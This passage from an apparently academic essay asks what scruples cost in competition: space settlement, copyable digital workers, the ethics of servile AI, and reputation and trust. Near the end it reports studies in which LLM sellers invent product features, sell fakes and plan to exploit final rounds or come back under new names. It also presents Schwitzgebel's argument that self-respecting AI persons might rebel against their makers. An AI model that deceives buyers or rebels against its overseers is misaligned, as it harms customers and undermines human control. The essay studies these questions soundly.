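Later authorities may also let the less scrupulous keep what they took. In 1870, New Zealand's Native Land Court gave Ngāti Mutunga 97.3 percent of the land on the Chatham Islands, although almost all Māori had by then returned to the mainland. Davis and Solomon explain that under the court's rule, whoever occupied the land in 1840 had the greatest rights. Moriori had lived there for centuries, but the invasion had taken place five years before that date. Any future settlement of claims in space will also need a cut-off date, and agents who expect one have a reason to occupy as much as they can before it.

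A constrained group could partly avoid this disadvantage by claiming territory before its rivals arrive and holding some of it in trust for latecomers. That respects the reason behind Locke's proviso better than leaving the land to whoever grabs it next. It works if the group's scruple is about leaving others a fair share, but not if the scruple is a flat ban on claims like the one in the Outer Space Treaty. Rivals will also reasonably wonder whether the group ever means to hand anything over.

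### Could anyone hold a star system?

Distances between stars may make defense far stronger than it has ever been on Earth. In the online discussion of Carlsmith's July 2025 talk on whether good values can compete, one commenter put the chance that space conflict mostly favours the defender at about 80 percent. They reasoned that targets in space are remote and that reaching them in good time takes a lot of resources, so whoever gets there first can hold them with a small fraction of their resources unless an attacker sends vastly more. On this view, leaving expansion maximizers entirely unchecked would lose only about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation.

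That figure seems too low even if the chance of strong defense is 80 percent, because it includes only what is lost when defense fails. A group whose scruples slow its settlement can also lose when defense is strong, because strong defense protects whoever settles first. If expansion maximizers reached 30 percent of the galaxies before anyone else, nobody could take those galaxies back.

Carlsmith was wary of how confidently people say that defense will win in space, and another participant asked the commenter either to give reasons or to withdraw the estimate. The commenter did describe one serious difficulty, which is that the most efficient structures in space may be enormous and unable to dodge, making them easy targets. Suppose such a structure would produce 100 units, while a hardened settlement produces 60 and needs only 1 percent of that for its defense. The settlement's owner appears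 to devote almost nothing to safety, but has given up about 40 percent of the output the larger structure would have produced. Scrupulous and ruthless owners would both bear that loss, so it would make the future poorer without necessarily changing anyone's share.

Vacuum decay is a more extreme worry. Some physicists think that empty space may not be in its most stable state, and that a disturbance could then start a change that spreads at almost the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. The commenter thought it about 40 percent likely that some agent could trigger this. Another participant objected that nobody can consistently believe in both such a weapon and strong defense. The commenter replied that strong defense means only that holders can keep resources from those who want to take them, and that vacuum decay would destroy the resources without anyone gaining them.

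The reply is sound as a definition, but it offers little protection to an agent with something to lose. In the model with *k*, spending on defense deters attackers who want a profit but does nothing against those who would accept destruction or are callous enough to threaten it credibly.

Another participant in the discussion pointed to a drawback of strong defense. If every settled system is impregnable, nobody can go to war to end an atrocity inside one. A group that permits itself wars of rescue but not of conquest would then gain nothing from that permission. It could have prevented the atrocity only by settling the system first.

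## What would it cost to refuse exploited, servile or mass-copied minds as workers?

A firm that needs another lawyer today has to find someone who spent about twenty-five years growing up and studying. If lawyers were software, the firm could copy one it already had, and the copy could start work at once. An economy free to copy, redesign and delete its workers could grow very quickly, and a group with scruples about how it makes and treats minds might not keep up.

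### Hanson's economy of copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out the economics of uploads, computer models of particular human brains that are detailed enough to behave as those people would. He assumed that engineers learn to copy brains before they can write human-level AI from scratch, so human labour remains valuable.

His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages will cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even start out in debt for its own hardware and pay it off. She keeps agreeing until contract lawyers' wages fall to her minimum. Most lawyers may find this reasoning repellent, but a few who accept it are enough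 to bring down everybody's wages if lawyers can't collude to keep them up.

Employers care about pay per contract drafted rather than per hour, so modest differences in ability have large effects. Suppose any upload costs 10 a year to run, and one lawyer drafts 100 contracts a year while another drafts 80. The first covers her costs at 0.10 a contract, but the second needs 0.125. Once competition pushes the price to 0.10, copies of the first lawyer can do all the work, and the second can't earn a living although he is only a fifth slower. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. He expected copies to do less well in creative trades, because a large family of copies would think too much alike.

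At first, few capable people would work for bare subsistence, which might keep wages above the cost of running a copy. Hanson doubted that this would last. Those who accept the lowest wages make the most copies, and lenders seek them out because they are most likely to repay. Uploads who are reluctant to copy themselves end up with a shrinking share of wealth, and so do those who copy themselves recklessly for the sake of it. Leisure survives only if it raises long-run productivity enough to make up for the lost working time. The result is a Malthusian economy, in which workers multiply until wages fall to the cost of keeping a worker alive or running.

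Total wealth still rises. People who own shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and keep getting richer, so someone who refuses to be copied need not end up poor. Hanson told such people to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage".

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) develops the idea in detail, describing a society that trains one brain emulation, or "em", for a job and then copies it a million times. In that society, the world economy might double every few weeks. Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, notes that the book puts the odds of its forecast being completely accurate below one in a thousand. Econlib (2016) criticized the book's reasoning as not rigorous, even if the technology is assumed to be possible. However, the argument about wages assumes much less than the book does. It would also apply to AI systems not scanned from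 a brain, provided they were cheap to copy and could do the work.

### Losing leisure, and perhaps consciousness

Average incomes have risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population. The philosopher Nick Bostrom attributes the slower population growth to the slowness of human reproduction and to people's limited interest in having children. Copying would remove the first limit, and selection could remove the second. If an economy doubled every year while the number of copies doubled every month, after a year output would be twice as large, the population would be 4,096 times as large, and income per head would have fallen to 1/2,048 of its starting level. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) concludes that a guaranteed minimum income would quickly go bankrupt if anyone could make copies freely.

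He describes two ways competition could then go wrong. In one, the fittest workers do nothing but intense, repetitive work, and those who make time for friendship, art or games fall behind. In the other, uploads start to outsource mental functions. An upload that can rent modules for arithmetic, language and finally decision-making has less and less reason to do these things itself. The most efficient systems might eventually be collections of modules with no conscious mind among them, so a rich and technologically advanced society might have nobody in it to enjoy it.

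Play might survive because it advertises ability, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts this because much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. An auditor could also inspect a mind directly, as a bank already relies on account statements rather than an expensive watch as evidence of wealth. He doesn't predict either outcome and says only that we have no strong reason to rule them out.

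A state could subsidize leisure within its own borders, but it would then have to compete with states that didn't. Bostrom adds that the state might cut the subsidy long before a rival overtook it, because it could foresee falling behind.

### Four refusals and what each one costs

A rule against copying anyone without consent would probably put a society at the smallest disadvantage. In Hanson's market for contract lawyers, copies of one capable volunteer can supply all the labour, so the society only has to find that volunteer and agree on a price. If the best worker refuses, a ruthless rival could copy that worker anyway, but the rival gains little if the best volunteer is nearly as good.

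The cost of a rule against deleting workers after use depends on how people comply with it. Without the rule, a firm could save a copy of a worker who has just come back from holiday, start a fresh copy from that file each morning and delete it each evening. Every day's worker would feel rested, although only one holiday ever took place. If the firm had to keep all the copies running at full speed, after a year it would be paying for 365 minds to get the work of one. Running the retired copies at a thousandth of normal speed would take only about a third of one worker's hardware after a year, though the bill would keep rising. The firm could also keep one worker on permanently and let it rest, in which case the rule would cost no more than the worker's time off.

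Many uploads might not want protection from deletion. Hanson expected selection to favour those who see the end of a short-lived copy as little worse than getting drunk at a party and forgetting it. A rule against deleting copies without their consent would therefore be less of a competitive handicap than a flat ban on deletion.

Rest and pay are both expenses for an employer, but they affect a group's share differently. An hour of rest uses hardware that could have been working. A wage above the running cost only moves money from employer to worker, so if both belong to the constrained group, the group is as rich as before. It also grows as fast if the workers invest as much of the money as their employer would have. If they spend it on copies of themselves, wages fall again. A society could prevent this by requiring anyone who makes a copy to give it an endowment, but it would then have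 fewer workers.

Refusing to make minds that want to serve means giving up very cheap labour. As Bales (2024) points out in *Against Willing Servitude*, nobody has to pay a willing servant a fair wage. It also means giving up predictability. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) argue in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* that an AI with a human-like capacity to reflect on its values should have time to explore other values and perhaps adopt them. They admit that such an AI might be substantially less useful, and more dangerous to people, than one with fixed values.

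The time a mind spends growing up need not be much of a handicap if a society permits copying. A mind that takes 20 years to mature and then works for 40 spends a third of its hardware time growing up. If a million consenting copies of the mature mind each work for 40 years, one childhood is a negligible share of the total, although each copy only remembers choosing its career, because the original made the choice. The society may not need to design eager workers either. If one volunteer in a million loves the job and would do it for almost nothing, the society can copy that volunteer and get much of what its rival gets by design. Some people will conclude that the scruple is only a small handicap, and others that it no longer protects anyone.

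### A fifth of the time off

Suppose two societies run equal numbers of digital workers on identical hardware and reinvest everything they produce. One works its minds all the time. The other gives its minds 20 percent of the hardware time for leisure, and doesn't make up the difference by buying what its rival's workers produce. Its output is 20 percent lower, so it reinvests 20 percent less and grows 20 percent more slowly. When its rival has doubled ten times, it has doubled eight times and is a quarter of its rival's size, or 20 percent of their combined total. After 30 doublings by the rival, its share is 1.5 percent. If the rival doubled every month, the first ten doublings would take ten months.

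The example assumes that hardware needs no power or repairs. If these take half of the rival's output, the rival reinvests 50 of every 100 units. The more generous society produces 80, spends the same 50 on upkeep and reinvests 30, so it grows 40 percent more slowly. A given amount of rest slows growth more when upkeep takes a larger share of output.

| What the society does | Growth compared with its rival | Share after its rival doubles ten times |
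|---|---|---|
| Gives 20% leisure | 80% | 20% |
| The same, but upkeep takes half of the rival's output | 60% | 6% |
| The same as the first row, but rest raises output per working hour by 10% | 88% | 30% |
| The same as the first row, but only a tenth of the hardware runs conscious minds | 98% | 47% |

*Shares from equal starts. The rival gives no leisure.*

Rested workers might produce more per hour, but they would have to produce 25 percent more to make up for resting a fifth of the time. If they did, the rival would give its own workers the same rest out of self-interest, so only rest beyond the profitable amount is a handicap. Carlsmith warns in the ForeCast interview that the profitable amount could fall to zero if someone builds a digital mind that needs no vacation.

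A worker can also have a good life without much leisure if it enjoys the work. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns against assuming that emulations would be miserable just because we would be miserable in their place. Requiring that workers not suffer could cost much less than requiring time off, because enjoying work doesn't necessarily take extra hardware time.

### Does a happy servant have a complaint?

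Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends building robots as intelligent as people that want, by design, to do chores people dislike. He accepts that slavery and rewriting an existing person's desires are wrong, but argues that a robot that comes into existence loving laundry isn't working against its will. He compares it to a retriever, bred to enjoy fetching, which we don't wrong by throwing it a stick. He argues that if the robot can choose its own ends, we respect them by letting it do laundry, and that if it can't, we wrong it no more than we wrong a washing machine.

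The usual objection is that the same argument would justify breeding humans to love laundry. Petersen answers that if breeding such humans is wrong because humans have a natural way to flourish, that reason doesn't apply to robots, whose only nature is the one their designers give them. Another possible objection is that a life of laundry is worse than a life of philosophy. Petersen replies that nobody has kept the laundry robot from philosophy, because a robot designed to be a philosopher would have been a different individual.

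Schwitzgebel and Garza reply with a scene from Douglas Adams, in which a talking cow recommends cuts of its own body to diners and goes off cheerfully to shoot itself. The cow gets what it wants, but it values its life below a stranger's dinner even though it has the abilities that would entitle a human to equal standing. They blame its makers for leaving it without self-respect. The cow's happiness doesn't answer this objection. *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (Schwitzgebel 2025) draws the more radical conclusion that an AI person with proper self-respect would sometimes put its own interests before ours, and would rebel if we oppressed it badly enough.

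Schwitzgebel concedes that a classical utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and suffering, would probably approve of a world full of delighted AI slaves. A utilitarian society could therefore use happy AI servants and be at no disadvantage to a ruthless rival. A society that agreed with Schwitzgebel would have workers who could resign, bargain and revolt. The two societies would face very different handicaps, even if both sincerely cared about digital minds.

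Bales objects that a willing servant has no desires of its own. It wants to vacuum only because some human wants a clean room, and a being whose every aim comes from someone else hardly governs itself. He doesn't think the retriever is a good comparison, because dogs have plenty of other desires and often want to fetch more than their owners want them to. His argument leaves room for a compromise that might be a fairly small competitive handicap, in which a mind enjoys some useful work but has many other interests and can change its mind. MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, reports that Long and colleagues (2025) also saw possible ethical problems in giving minds servile values, even if they enjoy their servitude.

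*Ethically Enslaving AI* (2025) proposes keeping conscious AI systems as property during a transitional period, with legal protections for their welfare. Owners would then bear only the cost of meeting minimum welfare standards. But Hanson thought it especially unwise to treat uploads as property, because enslaved and segregated groups have often rebelled. Chomanski, in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, argues that building servile artificial persons should stay legal even if it is wrong. Firms with scruples might then lose business to other firms, but the country as a whole would not fall behind.

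The loss could also be much larger than a fifth of the hardware time. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider mass-produced minds whose claims to resources would be superhumanly strong because, collectively, they could benefit so much from them. If such minds gain far more from each unit of resources than we do, a decent minimum for each might take few resources. But a society that sends resources wherever they do the most good could give these minds nearly everything and reinvest very little.

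### Can a society avoid the cost?

A tool without experiences needs no leisure or wages, and nobody wrongs it by switching it off. Schwitzgebel recommends such tools to anyone who wants obedient AI. If they were 5 percent less productive than conscious workers, a society that used only tools would still hold a 41 percent share after its rival had doubled ten times. Its share would be 20 percent if it instead used conscious workers and gave them a fifth of their time off.

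If Bostrom's modules turn out to be the most efficient workers, the ruthless society will use them too, and a society that only wants to avoid exploiting minds will no longer be at a disadvantage. A society that wants the future to contain as many happy minds as possible would still be at one, since making those minds would use resources that its rival reinvests. Tools could at least increase the resources available to conscious people, as Bostrom says of non-sentient robots.

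There is some evidence that tools can do the work. AI systems already do a lot of it, and Bales notes that many people think current systems are unlikely to matter morally. But nobody knows how to test whether a system is conscious, and Schwitzgebel thinks even a century is an optimistic estimate for settling the question. He and Garza recommend not creating AI systems whose moral status is unclear. A society that followed this advice might have to give up its most capable tools, including many that were not conscious, while its rival used whatever worked. The uncertainty could then handicap the society more than giving its workers rest and pay would.

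The evidence that good treatment makes digital minds more productive is much weaker. Nobody has measured the effect, and nobody can until we know which systems have welfare. Experience with human workers may not apply to digital minds, because human fatigue has biological causes that a designer could leave out.

No data exist on how much a ban on copying would slow growth either, but theory clearly predicts a large loss. Suppose two societies start at the same size. One copies its workers and doubles every month, while the other forbids copying and doubles every 20 years. After ten months the second society holds 0.1 percent of their combined total. If it had allowed copying but given its workers a fifth of their time off, it would hold 20 percent. The exact figures depend on a very speculative growth rate, but whenever copying is the main source of growth, a ban gives up most of that growth,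 while a modest welfare floor gives up only part of it.

Hanson therefore advised politicians to tax uploads and their copies instead of forbidding them. Such a tax, or a compulsory endowment for each new copy, would also keep a welfare floor affordable, because people would stop making copies that couldn't earn enough to cover the charge.

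## When do other agents reward scruples?

An honest borrower may get a lower interest rate, and a state that keeps its treaties may find allies more easily. But lenders and allies have to recognize the scruple before they make an agreement, which is difficult because anyone can promise to behave well.

### Commitment and the visible conscience

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling showed how losing an option can strengthen a player. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells his example of a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that she will go to the police. She promises not to, but he doesn't believe her because she would lose nothing by breaking the promise once she was free. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime, so that each could denounce the other. Few victims have such a crime to confess, but a victim who could not bring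 herself to break a promise would not need to confess anything, provided the kidnapper could see that about her.

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, proposed that a conscience can benefit its owner when other people can detect it. Blushing may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known to blush can be a great advantage in dealings that depend on trust. Frank extended the idea in a 1988 book. As Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt holds people back from cheating when cool calculation favours it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when they lose more by doing so than they recover.

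Commitment benefits angry, stubborn people as readily as virtuous ones. Suppose one person proposes how to split 10 coins, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. If everyone knows that the responder will reject anything below 7, the responder can expect to get 7. Greedy responders lose this advantage when people can choose whom to deal with, because proposers will look for someone more reasonable.

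### The price of telling people apart

In a simple numerical example of Frank's model, two honest partners earn 4 each from a joint venture, and two cheats earn 2 each. When a cheat is paired with an honest partner, the cheat earns 6 and the honest partner earns nothing.

If nobody can tell the types apart, cheats earn 2 more than honest people on average, whatever the mix, and honesty dies out. If everyone can tell them apart without effort, honest people pair up and earn 4, while cheats are left with each other and earn 2, so cheating dies out. However, a cheat who learns to fake signs of honesty, such as blushing, can again earn 6 by cheating an honest partner.

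In the intermediate case, people can spot a mimic but have to pay for the inspection. Say it costs 1 to find a partner who is certainly honest, so that an honest person who pays nets 3. One who takes a chance earns 4*h* on average, where *h* is the honest share of the population, so inspection is worthwhile only while *h* is below three quarters. Below that level, honest people check and earn 3 to the cheats' 2. Above it they stop checking and cheats flourish, so the population settles at 75 percent honest. Frank's *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* likewise treats a mixture of the two types as normal in human societies.

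In general, if inspection costs *s*, the honest share settles at 1 − *s*/4, so cutting the cost to 0.4 would raise the share to 90 percent. This holds only while *s* is below 2. Above that, honest people earn less than cheats even when they inspect, and their share drops abruptly from about 50 percent to zero. Better mimics raise the cost of inspection, so honest people could quickly lose a share they had held for a long time. Ao and Wu cite a related argument by Robson and Samuelson (2011) that successful signals of trustworthiness attract mimics until the signals become uninformative, which may set off an endless cycle of new signals and new mimics.

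### Which preferences evolve

Frank compared two types of people. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a more general method, the indirect evolutionary approach. As Wang and Wu (2023) describe it in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, preferences shape behaviour, behaviour determines material payoffs, and payoffs determine which preferences spread. An agent in these models may want something other than wealth, but how common its preferences become depends on its wealth.

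In a 2007 model of agents who meet at random, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found that the behaviour that survives depends on whether agents can see each other's preferences. When preferences are fully visible, only efficient outcomes survive, meaning those with the highest total payoff. For example, if everyone defects and earns 1, newcomers who cooperate only with each other earn 3 when they meet their own kind and 1 otherwise, so they spread. When preferences are completely hidden, self-interested behaviour is robust. Nobody can treat a scrupulous agent differently from a selfish one, so the scrupulous agent gets nothing in return for what it gives up.

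Dekel and his co-authors found that when preferences are only partly visible, a signal that fully reveals a partner's preferences can upset an otherwise stable outcome, even if agents rarely receive it. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that an almost uninformative signal cannot do this, however often it arrives. This suggests that an occasional thorough audit may help a constrained agent more than constant but vague evidence of its scruples.

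Hidden scruples can still survive if similar agents interact more often than they would by chance, a tendency called assortment. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, show that evolution then favours agents who are partly selfish and partly moral. The moral part is a preference for the act that would have the best results if everyone else did the same, which is why economists often call it Kantian. According to Wang and Wu, the stable weight on this preference equals the degree of assortment.

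Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 4. To a selfish agent, helping is worth −1. By the Kantian test it is worth 3, because if everyone helps, everyone loses 1 and gains 4. An agent that puts weight *w* on the test helps if −(1 − *w*) + 3*w* is positive, so when *w* is above a quarter. Such agents therefore help in a population where assortment exceeds 25 percent and refuse otherwise. In the report's terms, an agent like this is reluctant rather than constrained, because if the helper's loss rises to 3, it stops helping unless *w* is above three quarters.

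Wang and Wu let agents choose their partners instead of fixing the degree of assortment. Agents that simply maximize the pair's total payoff can do badly because they accept unfair divisions. Two other types do well when everyone can see preferences. One insists on an efficient outcome first, then takes as much for itself as it can. The other, a parochial type, gets satisfaction only from dealing with its own kind and maximizes the joint payoff within that group. When preferences are hidden, only the parochial type keeps its advantage. A scruple that covers everybody therefore has less support in this theory than one that covers fellow group members.

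### Being seen without being able to leave

Visibility can even do harm. In Ao and Wu's model, where everyone must play whomever they meet, it harms the users of moral AI. In their example, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Without AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. With moral AI, some of them cooperate whenever they make up more than a sixth of it, but selection then reduces their share to one sixth.

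If people could see each other's AI only half the time, the cooperators' share would stop falling at a third. Moral AI would be less useful, so cooperators would abandon it sooner and keep a larger share. The result resembles the Moriori case, in which the invaders' knowledge of Nunuku's law made the islands more attractive to attack.

If people in the model can refuse to play, there is an equilibrium in which everyone uses moral AI and refuses to play with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people adopt it too, since otherwise nobody will deal with them. Cooperators and selfish people then both earn 3, and selection against cooperators stops. The model also has equilibria in which selfish people keep their advantage, but none in which cooperators do better than selfish people, because a selfish person can adopt the same AI.

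### Reputation among strangers

People also help others who can never repay them. In indirect reciprocity, helping one person earns help from others through reputation. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1998 how well people must know each other's reputations for this to work. Suppose the cost of helping is again 1 and the benefit is 4. Helpers refuse only people they know to be refusers, and they know a given person's reputation with probability *q*.

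Among helpers, each pays 1 and receives 4, for a net gain of 3. A lone refuser pays nothing and gets help only from those who don't know about him, so he gains 4(1 − *q*). He does worse than the helpers if 4(1 − *q*) is less than 3, which requires *q* to be above 25 percent. For a cost *c* and a benefit *b*, the condition is

*q* > *c*/*b*.

This protects helpers who are already common. When helpers are rare, they waste help on people whose reputations they don't know, and rarely receive any themselves. With these figures and *q* at 50 percent, helpers must make up more than a third of the population before they do better than refusers. With *q* at 90 percent, they need to make up only about 4 percent. Good information therefore matters more when a scruple is new or declining than when most people already hold it.

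The calculation does not account for how strangers judge a helper who turns away a known refuser. If they hear only that the helper refused somebody, they may turn the helper away in turn. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched 4,096 combinations of rules for judging others and acting on the judgement, and in 2004 reported eight that keep cooperation stable at a high level. Under all of these "leading eight", people earn a good name by helping a good person and lose it by refusing one, but a good person may refuse a bad one without losing standing.

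The leading eight, the rules that work best, differ on how to judge a good person who helps a bad one. Four of them count this as bad, so an agent whose scruples forbid it to turn anyone away could lose its good reputation under those four. All eight also need observers to agree about who is good. If one observer thinks a refusal was justified and another thinks it was mean, they will also disagree about whoever later punishes or rewards the refuser, and the disagreement can spread.

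### Whom do people trust?

When people can pick their partners, someone with a bad reputation loses more than a single favour. Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argued in *A mutualistic approach to morality* (2013) that human fairness evolved through partner choice. Suppose two people can produce 10 together and equally good partners are easy to find. Someone who demands 7 loses out to a competitor who asks for 5, and someone who always settles for 3 could get 5 elsewhere. Competition for partners therefore pushes both towards an even split.

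They also argued that being truly moral may be the most efficient way to look moral, because people misjudge when they can cheat unseen. If cheating undetected gains 1 and getting caught ends a partnership worth 50, anyone caught more than about 2 percent of the time would do better never to cheat.

Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett tested whether people prefer partners with firm moral rules. In five studies published in 2016, participants judged people who had given opinions on moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants rated those who opposed pushing him as more moral and trustworthy, preferred them as partners, and entrusted them with more money in economic games.

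Later studies support this finding. In 2017, Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets independently reported that people placed more trust in those who refused the sacrifice, both in trust games and in public goods games, where members of a group choose how much to pay into a shared pot. In a 2021 study, Everett and other colleagues asked nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries about leaders' choices in the COVID-19 pandemic. People had less trust in leaders who would harm some people for the greater good, and more in leaders who wanted to help everyone impartially, wherever they lived. People seem to distrust a willingness to use others as a means, rather than concern for the greater good itself.

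Whether this trust is deserved is less clear. In Bostyn and Roets's studies, people who refused the sacrifice cooperated more in the public goods game than those who accepted it, but returned no more money in the trust game. Valerio Capraro and colleagues found in 2018 that people expected refusers to be more generous than they were. If saying they would not push the man is enough to win trust, unscrupulous agents can win it the same way.

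Jillian Jordan and colleagues found a more reliable signal of trustworthiness in 2016. Participants in their experiments could pay to help someone. In one experiment they could check the exact cost first or help without looking, and in another the researchers timed their decisions. Participants calculated less when others could observe how they decided. Observers placed more trust in people who helped without calculating, and those people did return more money.

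An example shows why partners might value someone who always keeps their word. Suppose you earn 3 from an ordinary deal and your partner earns 5. In one deal out of ten, keeping your word would cost you 12, while breaking it would cost your partner 60. A partner who thinks you will calculate what pays best in each deal expects to lose 1.5 per deal on average and stays away. A partner who is sure you will keep your word regardless can count on 5. You then average 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 12 = 1.5 per deal, compared with nothing if you have no partner. Here an absolute rule earns you more than calculating does, and more than a rule with a threshold that would release you in the costly deal. The advantage disappears if keeping your word in that deal would cost you more than 27.

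### Human buyers and AI sellers

Software gives its owners a new way to show their intentions, because they can publish its objective. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, studied a market in which only the seller knows whether a buyer's problem is large or small. A cheap repair fixes only a small problem, while an expensive one fixes either. An unscrupulous seller can do the cheap repair every time and charge for the expensive one. Human sellers could leave the decisions to an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choose its objective.

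With no rules against fraud and no disclosure of the AIs' objectives, 53 percent of buyers chose a selfish AI, which also charged less. When buyers could see the objectives, that share fell to 11 percent, and the share choosing an AI that maximized the joint gains of buyer and seller rose from 20 to 58 percent, although its prices were higher. Total earnings rose from 52 to 74 percent of the maximum. In this market, AI sellers with a visible scruple attracted more buyers than either selfish AI sellers or human sellers whose intentions nobody could see.

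Sellers did even better, however, when the only AI available was selfish and buyers did not know that. They averaged 1.9 each, compared with 1.5 when sellers chose their AI's objective and buyers could see it. Sellers as a group may therefore resist disclosure, even though it would win customers for the honest ones. The experiment also guaranteed that the published objectives were true. Erlei points out that without this guarantee, every seller would claim to care about the buyer, and buyers would learn nothing from the claim.

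The reward may shrink when the buyers are AI agents too. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, put GPT-5.1 on both sides of a similar market for 16 rounds. Letting buyers recognize sellers who had treated them badly before had only small and inconsistent effects on honesty, and default and self-interested sellers kept trying to defraud their customers. Buyers looked mainly for low prices and paid little attention to which treatment was more profitable for the seller. Honest sellers need customers who can tell why a price is low, and a buyer that considers only price gives them no reason to expect a reward. These results may reflect GPT-5.1 more than AI buyers in general.

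### Ratings and warranties for AI sellers

A marketplace can help its buyers reward honest sellers. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI sellers write product listings under competitive pressure. Even when the sellers were told to be honest, 63 to 80 percent of the features they added were false. AI buyers chose a listing with invented features over an honest one at least 80 percent of the time, and three of the four buyer models almost always did. An honest seller with an identical product would therefore lose most direct contests.

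The marketplace in the study could not check the facts, so it lowered sellers' ratings in response to complaints. Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so a strong flat penalty left honest sellers with only 91 percent of their sales. When Yang and colleagues ignored complaints below the level that an honest seller would normally attract, honest sellers kept all their sales. They also made penalties harsher for highly rated sellers, because buyers scrutinize trusted sellers less. A flat penalty would have been about 4.6 times lighter for the most trusted liars.

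The penalty alone hardly made the sellers more truthful. Fabrication fell only when the researchers also sent a seller a note, after its rating dropped, to ask it to reconsider what it had done. When the note stayed in memory, false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. But an honest rival's share doesn't depend on liars reforming, because a low rating reduces their sales anyway. A perfectly calculating liar could still keep its complaints just below the limit, but it would mislead only about 2 percent of buyers, or about 9 percent if only 30 percent of misled buyers complained.

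A warranty makes lying expensive immediately. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which ten GPT-4o sellers traded with ten GPT-4o buyers for ten rounds. A good product cost 4 to make and sold for 8, a profit of 4. A poor one cost 2, so a seller who passed it off as good made 6. Honesty was a larger handicap than that difference suggests, because each seller could spend only 18 a round. That was enough to make four good products for a profit of 16, or nine poor ones that would bring a profit of 54 if sold as good.

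In one version, sellers could deposit 8 as a guarantee of a product's quality. A buyer could pay 1 to challenge the claim and received the deposit if the claim was false. Honest sellers got the deposit back, so the guarantee cost them nothing, while a seller whose fake was challenged lost 2. If buyers challenge a fraction *p* of fakes, each fake earns 6 − 8*p* on average, which is less than the honest profit of 4 when *p* is more than a quarter.

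The number of fakes sold fell from 45.8 per run with ratings alone to 14.0 when warranties were added. Sellers' total profit rose from 1,234 to 1,625, and buyers' gains almost doubled. However, this comparison overstates the advantage of warranties over ratings, because buyers had so much money that they bought everything on sale, and sellers never lost customers over a bad rating.

The warranty failed when messages told sellers that they were in a price war. They sold 8.0 fakes per run with warranties and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Warranties eliminated fakes under pressure from higher platform fees and reduced them to 1.0 under financial distress. Lei and colleagues attribute the failure to the squeeze on honest profits. That would make sense in a real price war, where honest sellers would earn nothing if the price of a good product fell from 8 to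 4. But the platform set the prices in the experiment, so the messages may have changed what sellers believed more than what they could earn honestly. With only five runs per condition, the failure could also be due to chance.

### Where the reward runs out

Partners cannot reward conduct they never see, as Adeimantus noticed. A customer who receives a fake will notice sooner or later, but one who buys the work of a mistreated digital mind may get exactly what they ordered. A firm with nothing to hide can invite inspectors, and customers may then suspect firms that refuse inspection. Inspection works for falsified accounts or polluted rivers, where inspectors know what to look for, but much less well for digital minds as long as nobody can tell which of them can suffer.

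Rewards also weaken towards the end of a relationship. In the 16-round market, a selfish seller has no reason to protect its reputation in round 16. Buyers who foresee this ignore reputation in that round, so the seller has nothing to protect in round 15 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. When Lei and colleagues asked sellers about their plans in the ratings-only market, all of them intended to exploit the final rounds, and 63 percent also considered coming back under a new name. People do similar things. The same paper cites a finding that negative feedback on eBay sellers rises by 44 percent before they leave the site.

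A real scruple is worth most to partners in the last round, because it still restrains an agent when concern for reputation no longer does. If buyers could recognize a seller that would stay honest in round 16, they would pay it more in that round, and the reasoning that unravels honesty in the earlier rounds would not start. The same problem arises in a long contest when one agent is about to win. A state or company that will soon be strong enough to do without allies is in its last round with them, and they can no longer reward it for restraint. They would have to reward it earlier, before anyone had seen whether its scruples would survive that kind of temptation.

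Scruples earn less reward when they are easy to imitate, even where conduct is visible. A language model can easily produce a moving speech about integrity, so partners have reason to discount such speeches from everyone. A deposit is harder to imitate because only sellers who lie lose it. But an unscrupulous seller can also post a deposit, tell the truth about that product, and cheat wherever no deposit applies. Buyers are then paying for the guarantee, not the seller's values. Deposits help constrained agents by making honesty profitable, but give them no advantage over a rival that can bind itself whenever that is profitable. Constrained agents gain an advantage only in dealings that no deposit or contract covers, and only if partners can tell that their scruples are real.

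Scruples are least likely to be rewarded when they protect those who have nothing to offer. If two partners produce 10 together and one has no alternative, the other can demand 9 and still get a deal. Animals, conquered peoples and minds built to serve may be unable to refuse at all, so any reward for treating them well has to come from someone stronger.

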